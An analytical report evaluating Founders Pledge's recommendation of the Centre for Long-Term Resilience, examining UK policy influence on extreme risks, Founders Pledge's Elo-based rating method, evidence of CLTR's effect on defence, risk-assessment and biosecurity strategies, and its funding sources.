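# Founders Pledge's recommendation of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

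## What did Founders Pledge recommend, and why?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks, which are events that could cause catastrophic harm nationally or globally, such as an engineered pandemic or a failure of advanced AI. In August 2023 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended donating to CLTR. It repeated the recommendation in June 2024, alongside a long research report on AI.

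### The two organisations

Two former civil servants, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, founded CLTR under the name Alpenglow. The legal entity, which still uses the old name, dates from 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*, gives both names for the organisation.

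Mercer trained as a lawyer, worked at a public affairs consultancy and then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to a biography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, including the Cabinet Office, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. These careers fit CLTR's aims. CLTR's *About* page describes a government constantly distracted from long-term problems by immediate political business, and offers it expertise, "extra hands" and policy steps that officials can act on.

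CLTR works on three policy areas: AI, biosecurity and risk management. Risk management here means how a government identifies, assesses and prepares for extreme risks of every kind. In 2021, the EA Forum's entry on CLTR listed climate change instead of risk management. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a funder from the same movement, noted in its grant report *May 2021* (2021) that CLTR had also looked a little into development and animal welfare policy. CLTR now places extreme climate impacts and nuclear weapons outside its focus.

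Entrepreneurs pledge to give away part of their proceeds, and Founders Pledge's research team then helps them decide where the money should go, as *Our approach to charity* explains. According to *Our methodology*, the team picks problems by their size, whether plausible solutions exist and how little money others spend on them. It then looks for the organisations that carry out the best solutions.

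In a review of the research team's largest grants, Yang, who runs its communications, describes two routes for the money. In an advised grant, a member decides to give on the team's recommendation. Other grants come from pooled Funds that Founders Pledge manages itself. Over ten years, organisations that the team had identified as high-impact received more than $323 million through the two routes. Founders Pledge (2025) reported that members gave $143 million to such organisations in 2024, 69% more than the year before. Members also give a great deal elsewhere, and Founders Pledge put their donations to all charities at more than $950 million. A member can ignore a recommendation, so it does not guarantee a charity any particular sum.

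### The recommendation of 2023 and its repetition in 2024

Founders Pledge's original recommendation is a web page of a few hundred words titled *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The EA Forum entry, which goes back to 2021, dates the recommendation to August 2023 and records no earlier endorsement by Founders Pledge.

The second recommendation came with a much larger piece of research. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) announced a 140-page technical report and a condensed version for donors on 21 June 2024. According to the report, general, highly capable AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades and might arrive within a few years. It argues that companies are racing to build this AI without enough caution, that governments lack the staff and money to respond, and that the companies could come to steer their own regulators. It concludes that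 donors should step in to boost global resilience, improve government capacity, coordinate the major players and advance technical safety research.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names four organisations, one for each of the four aims: CLTR, the Institute for Law and AI, the Effective Institutions Project and FAR AI. If the two lists are in the same order, CLTR is the recommendation for resilience. According to a passage of the condensed report, quoted by a reader under the Founders Pledge announcement, resilience work should still help after prevention has failed. Its examples are contingency plans for a dangerous AI system, modelled on pandemic preparedness or nuclear wargaming, and infrastructure that makes such a system easier to shut down.

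The announcement describes all four organisations as promising and recently evaluated but gives no separate argument for CLTR, so the published reasons remain those of 2023. Commenters did not examine the choice of CLTR either. The most detailed criticism was of the announcement's account of AI risk. One commenter thought that companies have no special incentive to be reckless, because a catastrophe would kill their own staff too, and that the real difficulty was that nobody can foresee what wide use of AI will do. This disagreement matters less for CLTR than for a group lobbying for a particular law, because a government that cannot foresee the effects of AI has at least as much use for advice and contingency plans as one facing reckless companies.

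Tom Barnes, who wrote the 2024 report, joined Founders Pledge as a researcher in 2021 and was seconded to the UK government in 2024 as an AI policy expert. His main conclusion from the secondment was that governments are not prepared for the dangers of advanced AI, which is first-hand evidence of the need CLTR exists to meet. It also means that Barnes had worked inside the government CLTR advises when he wrote the report, in a field small enough that the same people keep meeting. The secondment came after the 2023 profile, so it cannot have influenced that profile.

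### Does UK policy matter enough?

Laid out as an argument, the profile has three premises:

- UK government policy matters greatly for extreme risk worldwide.
- CLTR has changed UK policy.
- More money would let CLTR do more. It had nine staff in 2023 and planned to have fifteen by 2025.

The conclusion depends on all three. A think tank could have an excellent record with ministers and still be a poor choice for a donor who cares about global risk, if British ministers' decisions make little difference to that risk.

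Founders Pledge supports its premise about UK influence by citing the country's economy, which is the world's sixth largest, its permanent seat on the UN Security Council and its alliance with the United States. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and CSER in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford supply expertise. The government was also unusually interested in AI safety at the time. In June 2023, after talks with the US President, the Prime Minister confirmed that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. He wanted the country to become the home of AI safety regulation. Founders Pledge infers from this that other countries may adopt policies that begin in the UK.

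Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The research centres give British officials good advice close at hand, which makes better policy more likely but gives the government no extra power over anyone. The Security Council seat has some value in biosecurity, because the Council can investigate complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no role in how companies train AI models. An AI company's office in Britain gives the government less influence over the company than a headquarters would. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. DeepMind's is in London, but Alphabet owns the company, and most of the strong rivals to these three are American or Chinese.

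An obvious objection is that the US and Chinese governments have more direct control than the British government over the companies that build the most capable AI. A British law can govern what a company sells in Britain, but it can do much less about what the company trains in California. A developer that finds British rules too burdensome can also release its product there late, or not at all, at a modest cost.

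CLTR's reply is better than the profile's list of national assets. CLTR believes that the UK can act as a "national policy test-bed and trendsetter", as a convener of other countries and as an ally to the United States and the EU. On this view, Britain can have influence without commanding anyone, because a medium-sized country can try something and show that it can be done, and larger ones then copy it or join the discussion. The summit fits this picture, as does the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) before their release.

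Later events have given the reply mixed support. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts the British institute among the strongest AI safety infrastructure in the world. But the institute, like its American counterpart, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Founders Pledge expected that on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office would become the first regulator anywhere with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI. It also reported that President Trump had signed an order in June directing the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access for agencies. Political support for the safety institutions had meanwhile weakened in Britain.

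GovAI, which the profile counted among Britain's strengths, also plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its training programmes, though, ran in both Britain and Washington that year.

Founders Pledge still gave to CLTR again in 2026, but its reason was noticeably more conditional than in 2023. In its 2023 profile, it called UK policy "critical for reducing global extreme risk". In 2026, it argued that Britain's safety institutions could become a model for other countries if they survived the current politics. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes the value of the work depend on the institutions lasting and other countries copying them.

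The objection is much weaker outside AI regulation. The UK government writes its own biosecurity strategy and national risk assessment, and doesn't need any Californian company to agree. Even within AI, a plan for what ministers would do in an emergency is useful wherever the system was developed, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to the resilience work that the 2024 report favoured. But such work mainly protects people in Britain. It would greatly reduce *global* risk only if other countries copied it, which again depends on the test-bed argument.

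The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than in the profile. British policy on extreme risk matters a good deal at home, but it influences other countries mostly by example. Whether that is enough for a recommendation depends on the alternatives. Donors could have funded similar work in Washington or Brussels, where policymakers have more influence but might have been harder for a small think tank to reach. The profile does not compare the Centre with these options.

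### How Founders Pledge judges policy charities

The profile also lacks a cost-effectiveness estimate, the amount CLTR was seeking, and any discussion of how the recommendation might be wrong. It doesn't mention a doubt that at least one earlier funder had put in writing. When the EA Infrastructure Fund made CLTR a preliminary grant in 2021, it worried that research on the long-term future might not be yielding enough specific policy recommendations for CLTR to pass on. By 2023 CLTR was doing its own research to generate proposals, which may well have addressed that concern.

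The missing estimate, at least, is deliberate. For charities that hand out bednets, Founders Pledge can use randomised trials to estimate lives saved per dollar. Its *How we think about charity evaluation* calls meaningful estimates of this kind "practically impossible" for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Randomised trials can't test, for example, how much a better biosecurity strategy lowers that risk.

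Expected value justifies backing such work anyway. It is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If $1,000 given to one charity has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none, the expected value is three lives. If the same amount given to another charity has a 30% chance of saving ten lives, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none, the expected value is four. (Founders Pledge's page gives six, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the ranking.) The second charity is the better choice even though it fails half the time, provided that the donor makes many such bets and cares about the total.

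Policy work is a more extreme bet of the same type, with a small chance of influencing something very large. Founders Pledge notes that raising the chance of success from 0.001% to 1% makes a grant a thousand times as valuable, so it trains its researchers in forecasting. When the chance is too hard to quantify, one researcher builds the case for a grant and others attack it, and only cases that the team considers watertight go through.

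Founders Pledge still has to rank one policy group against another. It used to score long-term projects in "Petrov points", named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. One point meant that a million dollars would improve the value of the whole future by one hundred-millionth of a percent. The team dropped the system because scoring took many people a long time, relied on their subjective guesses and made little sense to outsiders.

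Its replacement came from Barnes, who in 2023 suggested borrowing the Elo ratings of chess. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes how it works. Researchers take two organisations at a time and decide only which one does more good per dollar. They decide by "impact multipliers", features that tend to make a charity in a given field more effective. A newcomer starts with 1,000 points. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, up to a maximum of 32, and takes more for beating a highly rated opponent. A last step converts points into a final rating, so that every 200 points mean ten times the impact:

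final rating = 100 × 10^((points − 1,000) / 200)

The page's main example compares two imaginary organisations. BioPSA, which is much like CLTR, studies catastrophic biological risks and briefs the US government on them, while VaccDev is a laboratory that develops vaccines. BioPSA wins because it deals with all biological threats instead of particular pathogens, and because it influences government spending far larger than its own budget. Its final rating rises from 100 to 130, and VaccDev's falls from 603 to 462. VaccDev's rating is still more than three times BioPSA's, which is why Founders Pledge insists on several comparisons for each organisation.

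The example also shows how much the method favours groups like CLTR before anyone looks at their results, because influence over government money is one of the multipliers. That is reasonable if advocacy usually works, but the method assumes that it does, and a sceptic about think tanks would want to see evidence.

The conversion into a final rating also deserves some suspicion. Each comparison records only which of two charities is better, so a narrow win moves the points as much as an overwhelming one. In the ordinary Elo system, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% against the weaker player. Founders Pledge treats the same lead as a tenfold difference in impact. It chose that scale to reflect the large differences it expects between charities, but the comparisons can't confirm that the scale is right. The ranking may still be sound even if the multiples are wrong. Founders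 Pledge acknowledges that the system is imperfect, and one of its open questions is whether to replace wins and losses with probabilities.

Outsiders cannot check how CLTR fared under any of this, because Founders Pledge keeps its ratings model confidential and the profile includes neither a rating nor any objections from colleagues. The effective-giving organisation Giving What We Can has examined some of Founders Pledge's work, but its *Founders Pledge* describes an investigation of the Global Health and Development Fund, where researchers can draw on trials.

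## Had CLTR changed UK policy before it was recommended?

Founders Pledge credits CLTR with "a proven track record" of influencing policy. It cites the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, which mentions extreme risks from AI, and the 2023 UK Biological Security Strategy, which it believes relied on CLTR's expertise and contacts. In risk management, it cites the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the main risks to the country. According to Founders Pledge, officials extended the period the NSRA covers from two years to five and began an exercise to identify chronic risks, which build up over a long time.

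Founders Pledge wrote only that CLTR had "contributed to" these changes. An organisation contributes to a policy whenever officials use its ideas, text or labour, but it makes a difference only if the policy would have been worse, later or absent without it. Donors pay for that difference. A think tank can contribute to a policy without making a difference if other experts would have given officials the same advice.

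A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that officials had an 80% chance of adopting a measure anyway, and that a think tank's advice raised the chance to 90%. If they then adopt it, the probability that the advice made the difference is only one in nine:

(90% − 80%) / 90% ≈ 11%

If the advice had raised the chance of a policy change from 10% to 40%, and the change then happened, the probability that the advice caused it would be three in four, assuming that the advice never dissuades officials. That probability depends heavily on what the government was going to do anyway and who else was asking for the same thing.

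### What CLTR asked for in 2021

CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) before any of these policies appeared. *Future Proof* made 19 recommendations for the government to carry out within twelve months and put a price on ten of them. Toby Ord, the first author, was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSER's page for the report dates it to 2 June 2021 and lists eight authors besides these three. None of the eight gave CLTR as their main employer, although two sat on its board. Most worked at research centres in Oxford or Cambridge.

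*Future Proof* also records what the government had already started. In March 2021 ministers had published the Integrated Review, a plan for security and foreign policy. In it they promised to pay more attention to unlikely but catastrophic events and to re-examine biological security, and they mentioned an external review of the NSRA that was already under way. Much of CLTR's advice therefore concerned documents that officials had already decided to rewrite. That was a sensible way to get ideas adopted, but it makes the effect of the advice harder to isolate.

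Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report as required reading for leaders around the world, and several peers and former ministers endorsed it. Founders Pledge also lists oral evidence to a parliamentary committee, help with an Institute for Government report and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Times Red Box*. This shows that CLTR had access and an audience, but not whether anyone acted on its advice.

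### The Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mostly about adopting AI quickly. But in it the ministry twice promised to keep a broad view of the threats from AI, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". It also promised to hold talks with potential adversaries about safe use, and to set up a centre to assess weaknesses in AI systems.

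Of the several requests *Future Proof* made about defence, the one on nuclear weapons is the easiest to check. CLTR wanted Britain to commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether, and to persuade other countries to do the same. The ministry promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to follow. This promise still allows the use of AI that CLTR wanted to rule out. It is closer to an American commission's recommendation, quoted in a footnote in *Future Proof*, to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

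CLTR did not count the nuclear promise among its successes. *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a response by Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues published a week after the strategy, listed four ministry commitments that reflected their recommendations: to consider extreme risks, set up rigorous safety processes, promote responsible use internationally and develop better ways of testing AI. The list also leaves out two other requests from *Future Proof*, a new safety authority for defence software and a more usable definition of autonomous weapons.

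The response is good evidence that CLTR contributed. Its seven authors had commented on parts of earlier drafts and were working with the ministry on how to organise risk management. However, only one of them, Jess Whittlestone, was writing for CLTR. Five were from CSER and one was from GovAI, so "our recommendations" came from three organisations, although Founders Pledge's profile describes them as CLTR's.

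The UK Ministry of Defence had accepted the idea of extreme risk from AI, but not yet the changes that CLTR thought should follow from it. In the same response, Whittlestone and colleagues said they could not tell how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice, and asked for an expert panel on them. They also warned that existing safety rules would often be inadequate for modern AI. In *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the policy that accompanied the strategy, the ministry had promised to "continue to apply our robust safety and regulation regimes".

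Others can also claim credit for the safety measures. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's ethics panel advised on the strategy and played a key part in writing its ethical principles for AI. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), from a government body called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes how the unit developed the principles with the ministry.

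Neither account covers the words about existential risk, and here the case for CLTR and its partners is stronger. They used such language all the time, while few others who advised on defence in 2022 did. But defence officials also had a precedent inside government in the National AI Strategy of 2021, which promised to take seriously the long-term risk of highly general AI whose goals differ from ours. A draft from before the researchers' comments would show whether the words were already there.

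### The National Security Risk Assessment

*Future Proof* said that the NSRA tended to leave out future risks and unlikely risks, that its "reasonable worst-case scenario" was unclear, and that it needed a proper assessment of how vulnerable the country was. The NSRA's public version had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to 100 deaths.

On 7 February 2022, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), written on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and CLTR, directly called for the NSRA to look "well beyond two years".

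The change from two years to five hardly affects how steady risks rank against each other. A disaster with a steady 1% chance each year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years and a 4.9% chance within five, and other steady risks rise in much the same proportion. Some unlikely risks may now pass a fixed threshold for inclusion, but the main benefit is for assessing dangers that are still growing, such as those from a technology that might be harmless for two years and dangerous in the fourth. Five years is still short for risks that people measure over a century, as Ord does. The chronic-risks exercise should help more with problems such as antimicrobial resistance, which kills people every year rather than in a single event.

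CLTR's role is hardest to see in this case because Founders Pledge doesn't say what CLTR did to bring about either change. There are also strong rival explanations. The Royal Academy of Engineering's external review was examining the NSRA's methods before *Future Proof* appeared. A House of Lords committee on risk planning also raised the two-year problem before the joint paper did, complaining in 2021 that the NSRA neglected risks that emerge over a longer period or are unlikely to occur within two years. Ord and colleagues quoted this complaint to support their own request.

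The committee was not a fully independent influence, though. Ord had sent it *Three lines of defence*, a proposal for departments to manage their own risks, a central office under a Chief Risk Officer to hold them to account, and an independent institute to audit the whole system. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk urged the committee to make sure that any government risk assessment could handle global catastrophes. The committee later called for a Chief Risk Officer, one of the main ideas in *Future Proof*.

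*Future Proof* may have influenced the NSRA both directly and through the Lords, but much of the credit for that would go to Oxford and Cambridge. When Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, spoke in 2021 about the need to learn from outside experts on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters, she named Oxford's institute. The quotation appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's copy of the joint paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*.

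### The Biological Security Strategy

CLTR's requests and government policy match most closely in biosecurity. *Future Proof* made four main biosecurity recommendations, including one about metagenomics, which means sequencing all the DNA in a sample so that doctors can find a pathogen they weren't looking for. The UK Government published its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) two years later, and the strategy is still the framework for this work, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report July 2025 to July 2026* (2026).

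| *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Government strategy, June 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| One body in charge of preparing for all biological threats, ideally a National Centre for Biosecurity (£1 million a year) | A lead minister, a senior official responsible for the whole strategy and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office |
| A £3 million prize for a tool that turns raw metagenomic data into results doctors can use | More investment in metagenomics, and a national surveillance network meant to use it in time |
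| A Biosecurity Leadership Council, and an officer to link biologists with the security services (£1 million a year) | A Biosecurity Leadership Council |
| Screening of all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and regulation of machines that make DNA | Measures that "could include" incentives for screening and rules for selling or operating desktop machines |

That week, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) published *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, which welcomed the new leadership structure, the metagenomics plans and the Council as reflecting recommendations from the authors' organisations. Two of the six authors were from CLTR, three from CSER and one from both an international biosecurity organisation and Oxford. They had answered the government's public call for evidence and then attended several round tables with the officials in charge.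 They still wanted milestones for each goal and a formal commitment to pursue rules on DNA screening.

However, the government would have written a new strategy without any of them. The UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy call for evidence* traces the decision to the Integrated Review, which came out three months before *Future Proof*. Covid-19 had made the subject impossible to ignore, and the government put its spending on the pandemic at £321 billion. CLTR had pressed hard for attention to laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, but the previous strategy, from 2018, already listed both.

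Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, explained the strategy in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy* (Dowden 2023). He stressed the lessons of Covid-19 and noted that the strategy addressed several recommendations from a 2021 joint report by two Commons committees. He did not mention CLTR. The science committee's predecessor had helped to write the joint report, so Dowden may have credited it partly out of courtesy.

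Many others wanted similar changes. The call for evidence drew 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, according to the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022). About 31% of respondents supported a single accountable role or body for biological threats, while 54% skipped the question, so roughly two-thirds of those who answered were in favour. Respondents also raised the need to oversee DNA synthesis. *Submission of evidence to the Cabinet Office enquiry on the biological security strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) was a response from eleven academics. Its two lead authors later helped to write CLTR's published response to the strategy.

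The best outside acknowledgement goes to an individual, Cassidy Nelson. In a UK parliamentary record, a questioner cites evidence from Nelson and another expert to show that the old strategy's leadership had failed. Its governance board had apparently met only twice in two years, and the ministerial committee above it had disappeared in July 2019. Dowden later named clearer leadership as the main improvement in the new strategy. Nelson was an Oxford researcher and CLTR board member when *Future Proof* appeared, and worked at CLTR by 2023. The government then tried to fix the weakness Nelson had helped to expose. But the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* had also examined who should lead, and the committee had called for a dedicated national centre.

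### A worked example: the Biosecurity Leadership Council

CLTR can more plausibly claim credit for the Council than for anything else in the strategy, because the government used the name that *Future Proof* had proposed. But the idea is older than CLTR. On 23 August 2019, fifteen researchers and practitioners met in Oxford to prepare evidence for a parliamentary inquiry. In four hours they cut 46 ideas to eight and then to four. Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues submitted the result, *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (2019), on 9 September, two months before CLTR's legal entity existed. One of its four recommendations was a Biosecurity Leadership Council.

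Four of the fifteen later helped to write *Future Proof*, which repeated the idea and estimated its cost. In 2023 Rose and colleagues said they had proposed the Council in evidence to the 2019 inquiry, almost certainly this submission. That is fair as a description of the people involved, but CLTR as an organisation did not originate the proposal. Its contribution may have been to keep the idea in circulation for two more years and give the idea's supporters access to meetings with the officials who were writing the strategy.

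That is a contribution if officials listened. An evaluator would want to see the Cabinet Office's drafts to find out whether it made the difference. If the Council first appeared in the drafts after the round tables, and the notes of those meetings show CLTR proposing it, the case for CLTR's influence would be strong. If the Council was in the plan before officials met CLTR, the private advice added little, although *Future Proof* or the 2019 evidence could still have been the source of the idea.

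The 61 responses would also help. If only CLTR and its collaborators suggested a council, officials probably got the idea from them, but if a dozen trade associations and universities also asked for one, it would probably have gone ahead without CLTR. The published summary doesn't settle this, but it records wide support for forums that bring in outside expertise. The name is weaker evidence than it looks, because Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which Nelson and colleagues had used as their model and an official could easily have used too.

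An evaluator could fill the gap by interviewing officials, asking first where the Council came from, without mentioning CLTR, and then what they would have set up without CLTR's advice. The value of that advice would be very different depending on whether they answered "nothing", "the same thing a year later" or "a working group with another name". The Council's purpose also matters, because an adviser who got it created might not have got the kind of Council they wanted. The 2019 group wanted a central meeting point for everyone in biosecurity, which would help to shape policy. The government described a narrower forum with the life sciences industry for agreeing proportionate, "pro-innovation" ways to manage risk.

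On the public evidence, CLTR and its collaborators probably helped put the Council on the government's list. It is much less clear whether Britain would have lacked such a forum without their help.

### Advice given in private

CLTR's supporters can reasonably reply that private advice to officials leaves little public trace. Civil servants rarely credit outsiders for small contributions to a document, and an adviser who boasts of changing a minister's mind may lose access. CLTR's known work on the two strategies is consistent with this, since it included closed round tables and comments on unpublished drafts. Secrecy also limits the public record. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* acknowledges that some work under that strategy cannot be made public for national security reasons, and the NSRA itself is secret.

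This is a good reason not to hold the lack of public credit against CLTR. The bodies that did get official credit, such as the ministry's ethics panel and the Commons committees, had a formal role, which makes them easier to acknowledge. But the reply can't count in CLTR's favour either, because an ineffective think tank would receive just as little public credit. Secrecy also doesn't fully explain the lack of evidence, since CLTR could publish its submissions with their dates, and officials who have left government could say what they remember.

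A funder can also investigate more than the public can, by asking CLTR to share its comments on drafts in confidence and calling the officials who received them. Founders Pledge may have done this in 2023, but its profile describes no such check and quotes no official. Donors who relied on the profile had good evidence that CLTR took part in policy discussions, but very little about what would have happened without it.

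## How much money reached CLTR through Founders Pledge?

Public records suggest that Founders Pledge gave CLTR $102,600 at its own discretion. Other donors sent CLTR about $3.6 million more through Founders Pledge between 2023 and 2026. In these pass-through grants, the donor decided to give the money and Founders Pledge received and forwarded it. There appears to be no public figure for how much individual members gave on Founders Pledge's advice, which is the amount most relevant to judging the recommendation.

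### Founders Pledge's own grants

Nearly all of the $102,600 came from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, one of Founders Pledge's pooled Funds. Founders Pledge says the fund gave CLTR $100,000 for polling and communications in the first half of 2026. This grant was the second-smallest of five on frontier AI, which together totaled almost $1.2 million, including members' contributions.

The grant came nearly three years after the recommendation, and a lack of money doesn't explain the wait. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund made ten grants that year, worth $1.68 million, and still had about $7.5 million available in December. None went to CLTR, and most paid for unofficial diplomacy between the great powers, which was the fund's main strategy. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, a review of 2023, doesn't mention CLTR among that year's grants either.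 The fund gave away about $1.6 million at other times before 2026, presumably in 2024, and that could include an earlier grant to CLTR.

The other $2,600 came from a fund that invests donations for future emergencies and makes one small grant a year to keep in practice. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes the August 2024 grant as support for UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology. CLTR was almost certainly the recipient, because the description matches its work and Founders Pledge's 2024 report on the fund links to CLTR's website twice. The grant is less than 0.1% of what the fund now holds.

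Members' gifts are much harder to trace. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes CLTR but gives no amount, and either of the two grants above would be enough to put CLTR on the list. In 2023 the community gave $9.2 million to recommended charities working on global catastrophic risks, so CLTR's share must have been smaller.

The average amount per recommended organisation doesn't help estimate how much CLTR received. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* counts 96 live recommendations in 2024. Dividing that year's $143 million for recommended organisations equally would give each about $1.5 million. But more than $85 million of the total came through partnerships with very rich donors, who may have had no interest in funding British think tanks.

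### The pass-through grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating a small amount to the applicant where that recommender estimates the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the donor can adjust the final amounts. Founders Pledge has no part in this procedure.

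Founders Pledge becomes involved afterwards, as the "receiving charity". American charitable funds often use an intermediary because they find it much easier to give to a registered charity than to a foreign company such as CLTR's legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism was CLTR's intermediary in 2021 and 2022, and Founders Pledge took over in 2023.

The amount for 2023 depends on which SFF record one uses. The main list shows $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which the institute confirms, and $60,000 from Tallinn, for a total of $829,000. But the round's announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) shows that Tallinn had already made CLTR an early grant of $577,000. Under SFF's rules, an early grant that exceeds the final recommendation replaces it, so the $577,000 replaces the $60,000. Tallinn also gave $226,500 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme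 with different assessors. With these changes, the total is $1,572,500, nearly twice the amount in the main list.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,083,000 for CLTR, with Founders Pledge, Inc., the group's American arm, as the receiving charity. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $565,000 by the same route, including a $38,000 matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if CLTR raised money from others. In 2026, SFF recommended $432,000 and a further matching pledge of up to $650,000, with the British company, Founders Pledge, Ltd., as the receiving charity. All of these amounts are recommendations, and SFF warns that a few never become payments.

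This money doesn't show how much influence Founders Pledge's recommendation had. SFF had recommended $2.8 million for CLTR in three rounds before the profile existed, and it has not matched its 2021 total of $1.9 million in any later year. A recommender may have read the profile and thought more highly of CLTR as a result, or SFF's support might have fallen further without it, but there is no sign of either. Founders Pledge provided a useful service by handling the money, but another charity had been doing the same and presumably could have continued.

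Tax filings could easily make the recommendation seem to have raised more money than it did. Suppose that Founders Pledge, Inc. received the $1,083,000 from 2024 and forwarded all of it to CLTR. Its US tax return would list the sum as both income and a grant, while the return of the fund that sent the money would list a grant to Founders Pledge. A researcher who added the two grants would conclude that CLTR received $2,166,000. One who looked only at Founders Pledge's return would get the right total but could easily mistake Founders Pledge for the donor. The return wouldn't resolve this, because US charities generally report foreign grants by region and purpose without naming the recipient.

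The same problem could affect Founders Pledge's statistics. If the $9.2 million for 2023 included that year's whole pass-through sum, CLTR would account for about a sixth of it even if no member had followed the recommendation. In its accounts, Founders Pledge sets a stricter standard, which is to move money that its recommended charities would not otherwise have received. By that standard, a pass-through grant counts only if the service led the donor to give more.

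### CLTR's other donors

CLTR's largest known grant did not go through Founders Pledge. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy (a large American grantmaker, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) awarded CLTR £4 million over three years. It also promised to match CLTR's other fundraising, up to £3 million (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024). CLTR announced the same terms that October, in a statement preserved by the Longterm Wiki.

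According to the EA Forum, CLTR's smaller donors include the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave $100,000, and a private foundation, which gave more than £1 million. The Forum's source for the second figure is CLTR's 2022 annual report. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors much as Founders Pledge does, may have contributed $150,000 in 2024.

| Donor | Year | Amount | Receiving charity, if not CLTR |
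| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2021 | $1,898,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2021 | $100,000 | |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2022 | $908,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Future of Life Institute, through SFF | 2023 | $769,000 | Founders Pledge |
| Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | 2023 | $803,500 | Founders Pledge |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2024 | $1,083,000 | Founders Pledge |
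| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | £4 million over three years, plus a match of up to £3 million | |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2024 | $150,000 (unconfirmed) | |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2025 | $527,000, plus a match of up to $38,000 | Founders Pledge |
| Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, through SFF | 2026 | $432,000, plus a match of up to $650,000 | Founders Pledge |

### Did CLTR still have room for more funding?

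The profile's third premise, that more money would let CLTR do more, was plausible in 2023, when CLTR had nine staff and wanted fifteen. A year later, Open Philanthropy's grant alone was worth £1.33 million a year, enough for about fifteen people if each costs £90,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure). The expansion described in the profile therefore no longer needed other donors, and donations after August 2024 paid for something beyond it.

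CLTR still had sensible uses for more money. It could grow further than it had planned in 2023, while governments were giving AI much more attention. It could build a reserve for 2027, when the three years run out. It could also depend less on one American funder, which matters for a think tank that presents itself to British officials as independent.

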